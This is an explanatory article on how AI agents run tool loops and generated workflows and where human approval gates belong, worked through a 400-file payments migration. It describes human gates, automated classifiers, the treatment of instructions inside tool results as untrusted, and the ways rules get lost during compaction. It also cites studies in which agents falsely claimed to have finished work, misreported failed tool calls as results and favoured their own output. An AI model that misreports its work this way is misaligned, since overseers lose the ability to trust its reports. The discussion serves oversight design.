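# Agent loops and generated workflows: how AI agents act over many steps, and where to place human gates

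## What an agent loop, a workflow and a human gate are

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. A workflow is an executable plan that defines steps, such as model calls, tool calls and checks, and the order and conditions in which they run. It may coordinate one agent or several hundred. A human gate is a point where a run must wait for a person's approval before continuing.

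Suppose a software team takes payments through an old library, a package of ready-made code that 400 of its files depend on. The team has to move all 400 files to a replacement, merge the change into the main copy of the code, drop a database column that only the old library needs, and deploy the result to the servers that customers use. Mistakes in some of these steps are much harder to undo than in others. If an agent spoils a file in a working copy, the team loses a few minutes restoring the earlier version from version control. Reversing a bad merge takes more work. After a bad deployment, the team can put the old version back, but it can't undo the payment failures that happened in the meantime. Dropping the column deletes its data, and without a backup that is an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can practically undo. The order of the steps matters too. The old code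 reads the column for as long as it serves customers, so dropping the column too early stops payments even if all 400 files were converted correctly.

### The loop and the program around it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file. A tool is a function that a program can run for the model, such as reading a file, running a set of tests or querying a database. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named function with stated arguments. The harness is the program that receives the request, runs the function and returns the result. It also manages the text that goes to the model and applies permissions. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that a practical agent is better understood as a model inside a harness than as a model with extra capabilities attached. This view is useful for anyone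 who has to control an agent, because the model can only make requests, and nothing happens to the files or the database until the harness runs a function.

The cycle fits into a few lines:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
for step in 1 .. max_steps:
    if cost > budget or time > deadline: break
    output = model(context)
    if output contains no tool call: return output
    result = run(output.tool_call)        # if permissions allow it
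    context = context + output + result
    if size(context) > threshold: context = compact(context)
return "stopped at a limit"
```

In the payments job, the model's first output might be a request to search the code for the old library's name. The harness runs the search and adds the 400 file names to the context. The model then asks to read the first file, and the cycle repeats. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A turn in Codex normally ends when the model returns a message to the user, which may be an answer or a question, and makes no further tool call. This stop condition doesn't test whether the work is finished, so the run ends if the model stops calling tools after 380 files, just as it would after 400. Builders therefore often add a verifier, which is a test, program or separate model call that checks a result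 before the run continues.

The other stop conditions exist because the model might never stop by itself. Zhou and colleagues list the usual ones, which are limits on the number of steps, the cost, the time, and how deeply agents may start further agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent or a workflow has started. It has its own assignment and its own context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

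Context windows matter because the text grows with every pass through the loop. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window before the task is over. To avoid this, the harness replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary, which is called compaction. In early versions of Codex the user had to type a command to start compaction, but now it begins automatically once the text passes a set size. In Codex the replacement includes an encrypted item that a person cannot read, so finding out what the agent did requires the trace, a separate record of the run's states, actions, results and costs.

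### From single tool calls to workflows that models write

The loop took its present form in 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave a Google model a few written examples that alternated reasoning, actions and results. To answer questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. They capped runs at seven steps on one set of questions and five on another because more steps did not help. On a text-based game, the method beat systems trained on a thousand tasks or more by 34 percentage points. But on questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4 per cent, against 29.4 for the same model reasoning without tools. In one frequent kind of failure, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, then trained a much smaller model to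 decide when to use a calculator, a search engine or one of three other tools. They allowed at most one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly without producing an answer. In June of that year, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) brought tool calls to commercial developers, who could describe their own functions to a model and get back a structured request to run one. Each data source still needed its own connector, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed to replace these connectors with one open standard.

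In most of these systems, a person had arranged the steps, if they were arranged at all. A generated workflow is one whose structure a model or program creates for a particular task. Research on the idea began before 2025, but most of it dates from that year. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) tabulates twelve representative systems that select or build a workflow for a given task before running it, nine of them from 2025. In late May 2026 Anthropic added the technique to Claude Code, its coding agent, as "dynamic workflows". The model writes a script that starts subagents and passes results between them. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as the model writing its own harness, a looser use of the word than the one above. According to the product's documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*,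 the subagents' tool calls go through the same permission checks as any others in the session. The documentation's suggested uses include a migration of 500 files, slightly larger than the payments team's job.

### Template, run structure and trace

People use the word "workflow" for three different things, and Yue and colleagues give each its own definition. The template is the reusable specification, which exists before any particular input arrives. The realized graph, or run structure, is the arrangement of steps that the system uses in one run. The trace is what running that structure leaves behind, and they write it as

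$$\tau = \{(s_t, a_t, o_t, c_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}$$

where, for each step $t$ up to the last step $T$, $s_t$ is the state of the system, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the observation that came back and $c_t$ the cost.

Part of the payments job shows how the template, run structure and trace differ. The template might read: list every file that uses the old library; for each one, rewrite it and run its tests; if the tests fail, try once more. The same template would work for 40 files or 4,000. In this run the listing returns 400 files, so the run structure has 400 branches, each with a rewrite and a test. The trace might show that one file failed its tests on the first attempt and passed on the second, along with both versions of the rewrite and what they cost. The retry rule itself is part of the template, because somebody wrote it before the run.

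"A person approved the workflow" can therefore mean different things. Someone who approved the template accepted a procedure, perhaps months ago and with another codebase in mind. Someone who approved the run structure knew that the procedure was about to change 400 files, but not what any of the rewrites would look like. The rewrites are visible only in the trace and the changed files, which don't exist until the agents have done the work.

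A generated workflow makes the first kind of approval much weaker. Yue and colleagues point out that the reusable part may be only a vocabulary of permitted operations or a policy for combining them, with a new structure produced for each request. A person who approves the reusable part in advance knows which kinds of step can occur, but not which ones will. Some systems also revise the structure during the run, adding a verifier or another agent after a failure, so even a person who reads the whole plan at launch has not read the plan the system carries out.

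### What counts as a human gate

A human gate is a point where a run stops automatically and can resume only with a person's approval. An instruction in the prompt to ask before deploying is not a gate, because the model can still produce the deployment call, and a harness with no rule against that call will run it.

An automated check is a rule or model that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. It can be strict and can act thousands of times an hour, but no person judges the individual action. The ability to interrupt lets a person halt the run at any moment, but the run does not wait for anyone. The simplest way to tell these two apart from a human gate is to ask what happens when nobody on the team is available. At a human gate the run waits, an automated check still allows or blocks the action, and a run that people can only interrupt continues to the end.

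According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a human gate, an automated check and a way to interrupt a run. Before a workflow starts, a prompt can show the planned phases and ask the user to approve them. In "auto" mode, a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, reviews what the subagents do. During the run, the user can press one key to pause the work and another to stop it. Whether the approval prompt appears depends on the permission mode. It appears before every run in manual mode, unless the user has waived it for that workflow, only before the first launch in auto mode, and never in the mode that bypasses permissions. The same script may therefore have a human gate on one engineer's machine and none on a colleague's, so a buyer who hears that a system "has human approval" still has to ask which mode that applies to.

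The standards are similarly loose. The current specification of the protocol for connecting tools, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that there always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. It uses the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards is weaker than "MUST", and the ability to deny a call may not amount to a gate if the call goes ahead when nobody responds. In the same revision, a tool can ask the user for confirmation in the middle of a call, as the protocol's developers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog. Developers can therefore put the request for approval in the tool itself, for example in the function that drops database columns. OpenAI had already advised developers in its 2023 announcement of function calling that applications should ask the user before taking consequential actions, such as sending emails, posting online or making purchases.

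### How much happens between two human looks

Since then, the amount of work agents can do between human checks has grown, which makes the placement of those checks more important. Toolformer made one call per input, and ReAct took at most seven steps to answer a question. A single turn of Codex can contain hundreds of tool calls, and Anthropic caps a Claude Code workflow at 1,000 agents per run, each with its own loop.

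The payments team could put a gate at every tool call. If converting one file takes ten calls, that means 4,000 approvals. At fifteen seconds each, they would take someone almost 17 hours, most of it approving requests to read files. The team could instead approve once, at launch, but it would be approving a list of phases, and would have agreed to the loss of the column before any file changed.

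The team has to choose an arrangement between these extremes, and part of that choice is how to divide the job. A Claude Code workflow accepts no user input during a run except answers to the agents' permission prompts, and for sign-off between stages Anthropic advises running each stage as a separate workflow. The team could convert the files in one run and look at the result before starting another run to merge it. But the approver at a gate also needs to see something that bears on the decision. At the merge, the approver sees a change to 400 files, which is more than most people will read closely. At the drop, the approver sees one short database command. It is harmless or disastrous depending on whether any code still in use reads the column, which the approver can't tell from the command itself.

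## How the model picks a tool at each step

To pick a tool, the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text in its context window, and the tool's name is part of the continuation. No separate component makes the choice, and a command that drops a database column reaches the harness in the same form as a request to read a file. Anything that changes the text in the context window, such as a clearer tool description or an old error message, can change which tool the model picks.

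### One call from start to finish

For each tool, a builder gives the model a name, a description in plain words and an argument schema, which states what arguments the tool takes and of what type. In the payments job, a tool that runs tests might look like this in the format of Anthropic's *Define tools*:

```json
{
  "name": "run_tests",
  "description": "Run the automated tests for one source file in the working copy. Use it after every edit. Returns the number of tests that passed and failed, and the first failure. Does not change any file.",
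  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Path from the top folder, e.g. billing/refunds.py"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's servers convert the tool definitions to text and put them in the model's instructions. The model never receives the code behind a tool, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. If `run_tests` also cleared a cache that other programs rely on, the model could learn this before calling the tool only from its description. Anthropic considers the description by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs, and recommends writing at least three or four sentences.

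Suppose the agent has just rewritten `billing/refunds.py`, one of the 400 files. The model's next output contains this request:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_017",
  "name": "run_tests",
  "input": { "path": "billing/refunds.py" }
}
```

The output also carries the stop reason `tool_use`, and the harness continues the loop for as long as it receives that value. It looks up the tool, compares the arguments with the schema, applies its permission rules and runs the tests. Then it sends back the result as text, with the identifier of the request:

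```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_017",
  "content": "11 passed, 1 failed. test_partial_refund: expected 12.50, got 1250"
}
```

This is an ordinary result, because the tool worked and only the code failed. The refund came out a hundred times too large, which suggests that the new library uses cents. With that line in its context, the model will most likely call the tool to edit the file again and then rerun the tests.

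If the tool fails, or the call lacks a required argument, the harness returns the error message in the same kind of block and sets `is_error` to true. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude then corrects an invalid call and retries two or three times before apologising to the user. Builders can prevent most malformed calls with a strict mode, which restricts the model's output to calls that fit the schema. But a call that fits the schema can still be wrong. For example, the path `billing/refund.py`, without the "s", is a valid string even if no such file exists.

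Tool results sit in the same context window as the user's instructions, and the model has to tell them apart. A comment in one of the 400 files might read "do not run tests on this module", and the model has to treat it as part of the file, not as an order. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* states that the company trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted. If a builder puts genuine instructions there, Claude may therefore refuse to follow them or ask the user to confirm them.

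A builder might also want to require a test run after every edit. Anthropic's API has a setting that forces the model to call a particular tool, but several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an error when the setting is used. The harness can still run the tests itself after each edit, whether or not the model would have chosen to run them.

### How many tools, and when to load them

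The team could give its agent separate tools for creating, reviewing and merging a code change, or a single tool with an `action` argument. Anthropic recommends the single tool, because having fewer tools makes confusion less likely. Separate tools are easier to control, because a harness can block `merge_change` by name but must inspect the `action` argument of every call to the combined tool. The broadest tool is a shell, which runs any command the model writes. It covers needs nobody foresaw, but it is much harder to write a rule that recognises every command capable of deleting data than a rule about one tool named `drop_column`. For the payments job, it seems sensible to combine the harmless operations, keep merging, deploying and dropping the column as separate tools, and make sure the shell has no database password.

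Every tool description takes up space, even if the model never calls the tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives an example in which the definitions of 58 tools from five services use about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before any work begins. Claude's accuracy in choosing tools also "degrades significantly" beyond 30 to 50 tools, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*.

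The usual remedy is to load tool descriptions on demand. The model starts with a search tool and a few others. When it needs another, it searches the catalogue, and the provider adds the full definitions of the three to five best matches to the context. Anthropic says the token saving is typically over 85 per cent. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent for the later Opus 4.5. The later model gained much less, so current models may benefit even less. OpenAI has offered tool search since its gpt-5.4 model, according to its *Function calling*.

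Searching for tools adds a step, and the search may miss a tool with a vague description. Anthropic therefore advises builders to keep the three to five most used tools always loaded. An agent with fewer than ten tools, which would be enough for the payments job, gains little from searching.

### Several calls in one output

A model can request several tool calls in one output. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the harness decide whether to run them together or one at a time. Reading ten files at once is safe and saves time, but editing a file and testing it at once is unsafe because the tests may run on the old version and pass. If the harness runs the calls in order and one fails, it should still return a message for each skipped call, so that the model doesn't continue as if those calls had run.

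How the harness returns results also affects the model's later choices. If it returns the results of parallel calls in separate messages, Claude makes fewer parallel calls afterwards, apparently because it imitates the series of single calls now in its context.

### Letting the model write code that calls tools

Parallel calls still put every result into the context window. To avoid this, the model can write a short program that calls the tools and returns only what the model needs. CodeAct, a 2024 research method, had models write Python code instead of structured calls. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a related technique called programmatic tool calling. The model's code runs in an isolated environment and reaches the outside world through the tools. When the program calls one of the builder's own tools, it pauses, and the harness receives an ordinary tool call that it can check, run or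 refuse. The result goes to the program and stays out of the context window.

Suppose the agent has to find out how ten files use the old library. Its context holds 5,000 tokens at the start, each call with its result adds 2,000, and a script with a short summary adds 700 in all. The harness sends the whole conversation with every request to the model. With a starting context of $B$ tokens and $r$ tokens per call, $n$ calls in sequence therefore need

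$$(n+1)B + r\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total.

| Way of making ten calls | Requests to the model | Total input tokens | Context at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One after another | 11 | 165,000 | 25,000 |
| All in parallel | 2 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| One script | 2 | 10,700 | 5,700 |

Calling tools in parallel avoids most of the repeated sending of the same text, but only the script keeps the context window nearly empty. A provider's cache can lower the price of repeated text, but the text still takes up space in the window.

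Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* estimates that ten direct calls use roughly ten times as many tokens as one script, but that is a favourable case. In Anthropic's own evaluations, the technique cut input tokens by about 38 per cent on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On simulated customer service, where the agent makes one or two calls at a time, it raised the cost by about 8 per cent and left the scores unchanged. A script saves nothing if the model must think about each result before choosing the next call.

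Scripts also reduce oversight. The model does not see results while a script runs, so an odd answer on the third file won't change what happens to the fourth unless the script provides for it. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls for writes and for actions that need approval, so that it stays clear who authorised what. A human gate inside a script can also time out. Anthropic's environment waits about four minutes for a tool's result and then reports a timeout, after which Claude typically retries the call. An approver who takes five minutes could therefore get the same request twice, and if both go through, the action may happen twice. The payments team can safely use a script to search the 400 files, but should keep the database command as a direct call.

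### How models learn to choose

ReAct taught models the loop through a few written examples in the prompt, which was a fragile method. Yao and colleagues examined failures on questions that spanned several Wikipedia passages. In 23 per cent of these failures, a search returned nothing useful and the model then struggled to recover. They also trained smaller models to reproduce 3,000 runs that had ended in a correct answer. After this training, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better with ReAct than a 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the prompting methods they compared.

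Training of this kind needs good examples, and Toolformer showed how a model could produce its own. Schick and colleagues had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text and kept a call only if

$$L^{-} - L^{+} \geq \tau$$

Here $L^{+}$ measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow when it has both the call and its result. $L^{-}$ is the same measure with either no call or a call without its result, whichever gives the lower value, and $\tau$ is a threshold. In a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants, for example, a calculator's result makes "29%" much easier to predict, so the call stays in the training text. The test scores one call at a time and doesn't measure whether a sequence of 30 calls will convert a file.

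Reinforcement learning works on whole runs. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each run by its outcome, and training makes the outputs of the better runs more likely. In its basic form, each run changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability of output $a_t$ given the context $h_t$ at step $t$, and $A_t$ is the credit for that step. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, derives a widely used version, proximal policy optimization, which limits how far one update can move the model.

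The hard part is setting $A_t$. If only the outcome has a score, a simple choice is to give every step in a run the same credit, which is the run's score minus the average over all attempts at the task. For example, if a model tries to convert a file eight times and the tests pass in six runs, the average is 0.75, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Every call in a successful run gets a credit of +0.25, including searches in the wrong folder. Every call in a failed run gets −0.75, even if 19 of the 20 calls were sensible and a single edit broke the file.

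Over many runs such errors tend to cancel out, because useless searches also occur in failed runs. But the longer the run, the harder it is to judge any one step from the final score. A bad choice at step 4 may do no visible harm until step 40. To measure its effect directly, a developer would have to restart the run from step 4 many times with different choices, which takes a lot of compute. Developers can also score intermediate steps, for instance by rewarding each passed test, but then the model may learn to repeat easy tests instead of finishing the job.

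Training also gives models preferences among tools. Anthropic says it trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used its own definitions of a shell, a text editor and a few other tools, and that Claude calls these more reliably than custom equivalents. It gives no figures for the difference, but a builder who replaces a standard tool with a custom one should test both.

### Wrong tools and invented arguments

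According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Confusing these two could send a private message to a whole group. The payments job would have the same problem if it had similarly named tools for the test database and the real one. Anthropic advises builders to write descriptions that state when to use a tool as well as what it does.

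Models also invent arguments that the schema doesn't contain, or supply values outside the permitted list. Strict mode prevents invented arguments, but Anthropic does not support it for tools that a script calls. Sample calls in the tool's definition help with conventions that a schema can't express, such as which optional fields belong together. In Anthropic's internal tests, these samples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72 to 90 per cent.

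### When a habit outlasts the tool

The model chooses its next tool based on text that includes its earlier calls, so it can settle into a routine during a run. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, examined what happens when that routine stops working. The test is adapted from a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

Each agent handled 90 requests to arrange meetings in one session. It had fifteen simulated tools for finding a free time, in three groups of five. The groups differed only in names and descriptions, and only one group worked at a time. Calls to the others returned only a failure message. After request 15, a different group worked instead. After requests 40 and 65, Ye split the session into three branches, each with a different group working. The branch that kept the current group served as a control.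 Each model went through this sixteen times.

The first three columns of figures below cover the 25 requests after request 40. They compare the control with the branch in which the third group, which had never worked before, took over. A request counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool, used the necessary supporting tools and took no forbidden action, such as sending an email. The last column gives Ye's main score, averaged over all branches, without and with an extra instruction.

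| Model | Completed, no change | Completed, new group | No call to the working group | Score without → with instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 13% | 0.14 → 0.86 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 66% | 34% | 0.38 → 0.74 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 60% | 39% | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 39% | 57% | 0.25 → 0.32 |

The score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

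$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share after change $k$. It punishes unnecessary calls as well as missed ones. That is why gpt-5.5 scores only 0.14 although it completed most requests. It usually found the working group but went on calling the broken ones alongside it, which costs time and money without spoiling the result. In six runs with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent completed 99 per cent of requests after the change to the new group, in much the same way.

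The weaker results come from agents that never found the working tools. In one run, deepseek-v4-pro settled on the first group of tools at the start and was still calling it 50 requests after it had failed. At request 41, it noted "All failed" in its reasoning, took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead, drafted the email and ended with "Done." In another run, mimo-v2.5 made eight calls to broken tools and then drafted an email saying that no time was free, when in fact the tools had failed.

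Clearer error messages barely changed the scores. Ye repeated part of the test with gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4-pro, using messages that described the tool as temporarily unavailable, but ran each model only four or five times. The extra instruction to keep using the tool that had just worked, and to switch groups as soon as it failed, had a much larger effect. With it, both models called the working group in every request after the switch to the new group. It hardly changed the behavior of the two weaker models.

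The wording of the tools' descriptions also affected which tools agents used. With two other sets of simulated tools, Ye described the same groups of tools either as competing providers or as complementary parts of one service. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents used fewer groups per request when the groups were described as competitors. With gpt-5.5, the average number of storage providers used per request fell from all five to about one.

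Real tools seldom come in three interchangeable sets, and stronger models than these four are now available. But the same mistake could occur at many points in a long migration, for example if the service behind `run_tests` goes down after file 200. The payments team can add an instruction like Ye's, though it can't count on every model to follow it. It is more dependable to have the harness count consecutive failures and, after the third, withdraw the tool or stop the run. This works only for failures that the tool reports. If `run_tests` began to skip tests and still returned "12 passed", the output would give neither the model nor a failure counter any sign of the problem.

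## Choosing between a fixed workflow, an open loop and a generated workflow

Before building anything, the payments team has to decide who will plan the work and when. In a fixed workflow, a developer writes the plan as code that calls a model only for certain steps, such as rewriting a file. In an open agent loop, the model decides what to do turn by turn, so the plan exists only in its context window. In a generated workflow, a model first studies the task and writes a workflow, which a program then carries out. The choice affects what the job costs, how it is likely to fail, and whether anyone can read the plan before it takes effect.

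### When the structure is settled and how much can change

Yue and colleagues sort designs by when the system settles its structure and how much of that structure can change once a task arrives. A system can settle its structure before deployment, just before a run or during it. Once a task arrives, some systems can't change their structure at all, while others select parts of a larger fixed structure, generate a new one, or edit the one already running. The survey's main tables cover four of the twelve combinations, and its definitions rule out most of the rest.

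| Structure settled | What can change | A system from the survey | The same idea in the payments job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Nothing | AFlow searches for a good workflow in advance and then reuses it | Every file gets a rewrite, a test and at most one retry |
| Before the run | Select | Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration estimates how hard a request is and chooses steps and models to match | Easy files skip the review step |
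| Before the run | Generate | FlowReasoner composes a new workflow for each request | A model reads the code and plans this particular migration |
| During the run | Edit | DyFlow revises its next steps as results come in | After repeated failures in the refund code, the system adds an agent to investigate |

Claude Code's dynamic workflows belong in the third row. Some systems fit two rows. AutoAgents, for example, drafts a team and a plan before the run and revises both during it.

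In this scheme, a retry rule written in advance doesn't make a workflow dynamic. A plain agent loop also counts as fixed, because its cycle never changes. But in an open loop the model decides whether to deploy before dropping the column, while in a fixed workflow a developer has already decided. The two questions therefore help compare workflows, but they don't replace the question of who holds the plan.

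### Weighing quality against cost

The survey expresses the choice as one objective. In shortened form, the best design is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau; x) - \lambda\, C(\tau)\right]$$

where $x$ is the task, $\tau$ the trace of a run, $R$ the quality of the result and $C$ the cost. The number $\lambda$ states how much quality the team would give up to save one unit of cost. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the tasks, the workflows that the system might choose for them, and the chance variation between runs.

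Suppose a fixed workflow converts 90 per cent of the 400 files correctly and costs $100 to run, while a generated one converts 96 per cent and costs $300. These figures are invented. With quality measured as the share of files converted, the scores are:

| $\lambda$ (quality per dollar) | Fixed: $0.90 - 100\lambda$ | Generated: $0.96 - 300\lambda$ | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.89 | 0.93 | Generated |
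| 0.0003 | 0.87 | 0.87 | Equal |
| 0.0005 | 0.85 | 0.81 | Fixed |

The generated workflow converts 24 more files for an extra $200, or about $8.33 per file. That is worth paying if an engineer would otherwise need half an hour to repair each failed file by hand, but not if the company is about to retire the product the files belong to.

The calculation must also include the cost of writing the fixed workflow. If that takes $1,000 of a developer's time and the team uses the workflow once, the fixed design costs $1,100 and is the worse choice at any value of $\lambda$. Over twenty similar migrations, the development cost falls to $50 per run, and the generated workflow justifies its price only if an extra converted file is worth more than $6.25.

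Because the objective is an average, a design can score best even if it destroys the database column in one run out of a hundred. The team could give such a run a very large negative score, but it is simpler to leave the column out of the comparison and control that step separately.

### Three failures of one long context

The example assumed that a generated workflow does better work. Two Anthropic engineers, writing about Claude Code's dynamic workflows, give three reasons why it might. The longer Claude works on a complex task in one context window, they write, the more prone it becomes to three failures:

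- It stops early and declares the job done, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. They call this "agentic laziness".
- It favours its own results when asked to check them.
- It gradually loses the original goal, especially after compaction, when instructions of the form "don't do X" can disappear.

The article's remedy is to give each subagent its own context window and a narrow goal. The article contains no measurements, and Anthropic earns money from the extra tokens that workflows use. Other studies, most of them independent of Anthropic, have measured each of the three failures.

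There is strong evidence that agents stop too early. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which a patient needs help obtaining care. Of the 1,053 runs that fell short of the required outcomes, 71 per cent ended because the agent declared itself finished while work remained. Only 219 runs reached the limit of 150 actions. Of the 717 closing reports that clearly claimed completion, 32 per cent were false. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a research agent wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended the run after about 65 seconds, without writing any experiment code.

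Laziness may be the wrong name for this, because agents also carry on for too long. *Termination Lag* (2026) tested the code after every step of coding agents' runs, without showing the agents the results. In successful runs, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps, depending on the setting, came after the code was correct. Stopping too early and carrying on too long both suggest that agents are poor at recognising when a task is complete. An outside check can help, even in a single loop. In a small test with simulated tools, *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared an ordinary controller with one that required evidence before a run could end. Starting from unfinished work, agents stopped too soon in 40 of 66 runs with the ordinary controller and in none of 66 with the stricter one, though the stricter one had drawbacks of its own.

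Models also judge their own work less accurately in the conversation that produced it. Researchers from the MATS programme and Anthropic asked models to rate code changes they had just written (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, *Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026). They measured how well the ratings separated working changes from faulty ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ratings scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 later in the same conversation, and 0.89 in the same reply as the code. Telling the model that it had written the code did not cause the bias by itself, which supports the case for a reviewer with a separate context window.

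But a fresh context may not remove every form of favouritism. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of models acting as judges, compared their verdicts with those of people and unrelated models, and found that most judges favoured answers from their own model family. For the payments job, tests are a better check than a second copy of the same model. Where tests can't settle a question, a reviewer from another model family is preferable.

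The loss of instructions in summaries is the best documented of the three failures. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing from the summary after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints. This loss did not show up in the agents' scores. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier and more often had no measurable effect on the quality of the work.

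The same team examined 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. Summaries dropped 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. In the payments job, a summary would therefore probably keep "move to the new library" but would be much more likely to drop "don't touch the column until the new code is live". *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) found heavier losses in a synthetic test, where 46 per cent of 20 project constraints remained after three rounds of summarising, though Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival form of memory. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the model that writes a summary also often adds its own plans, which the agent cannot afterwards tell from established facts.

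All three failures are real and are reasons to keep the plan outside a single context window, but they don't show that a model should write the plan. A loop written by a developer can also go through 400 file names without stopping at 380, send each result to a separate reviewer and repeat the rule about the column in every prompt. Separate windows don't guarantee that each subagent has the rule, because a subagent receives only what the workflow passes to it. If the script omits the rule, all 400 subagents start without it. Salle and colleagues left a direct comparison between subagents and compaction to future work.

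### One agent or a team

Dividing a job among agents takes extra tokens, because the agents have to tell each other what they know. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT measured this in 260 configurations. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, all with the same tools and matched computing budgets. The table shows average success rates for the single agent and for whichever kind of team did best.

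| Task | Single agent | Best of four teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% |

Even if we choose the best team after seeing the results, only financial analysis shows a large gain. In that task, one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations. Teams did badly at planning in Minecraft because each step depends on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work. Averaged over all teams and tasks, performance changed by −0.3 per cent compared with a single agent.

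Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule is a weak guide because office tasks are an exception in their own results, two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, and the models date from 2025. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the statistical effect behind the rule was not significant under a stricter correction. They tested the rule on simulated customer service, where teams did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The average loss in their main analysis was 28 percentage points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. But their design put the team at a disadvantage, since the planning agent never saw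 the tool definitions.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) offer a theoretical reason for such results. A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the task than the sender had, and it usually contains less. With equal reasoning budgets, one agent that makes perfect use of its context should therefore do at least as well as a team. Their experiments on questions with several linked steps mostly supported this. By the same argument, teams should become competitive when one agent no longer uses its context well or when the team has a larger budget. A long run with many compactions plausibly meets the first condition.

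Some results do favour structure. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate between agents scored 1.3 percentage points higher than repeated sampling from a single model on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, using a similar amount of compute. A layered mixture of models scored 2.7 points higher. The advantage may be greater when more compute is available. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of writing code together with proofs that it is correct, a system that divided the work into subgoals made good use of up to about 1,200 model calls. With a sequential agent, starting a second, independent attempt was better than continuing past about 22 calls.

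None of these experiments closely resembles converting 400 files, which is easier to split into separate tasks than financial analysis and hardly requires the subagents to communicate. Merging, deploying and dropping the column must happen in a strict order, like the steps in the Minecraft task, so a team of agents would help little there.

### When a fixed workflow is enough

Yue and colleagues conclude that a fixed workflow is often sufficient when there are few possible steps, a trustworthy check can tell good results from bad, and the work repeats often enough to justify the effort of designing the workflow.

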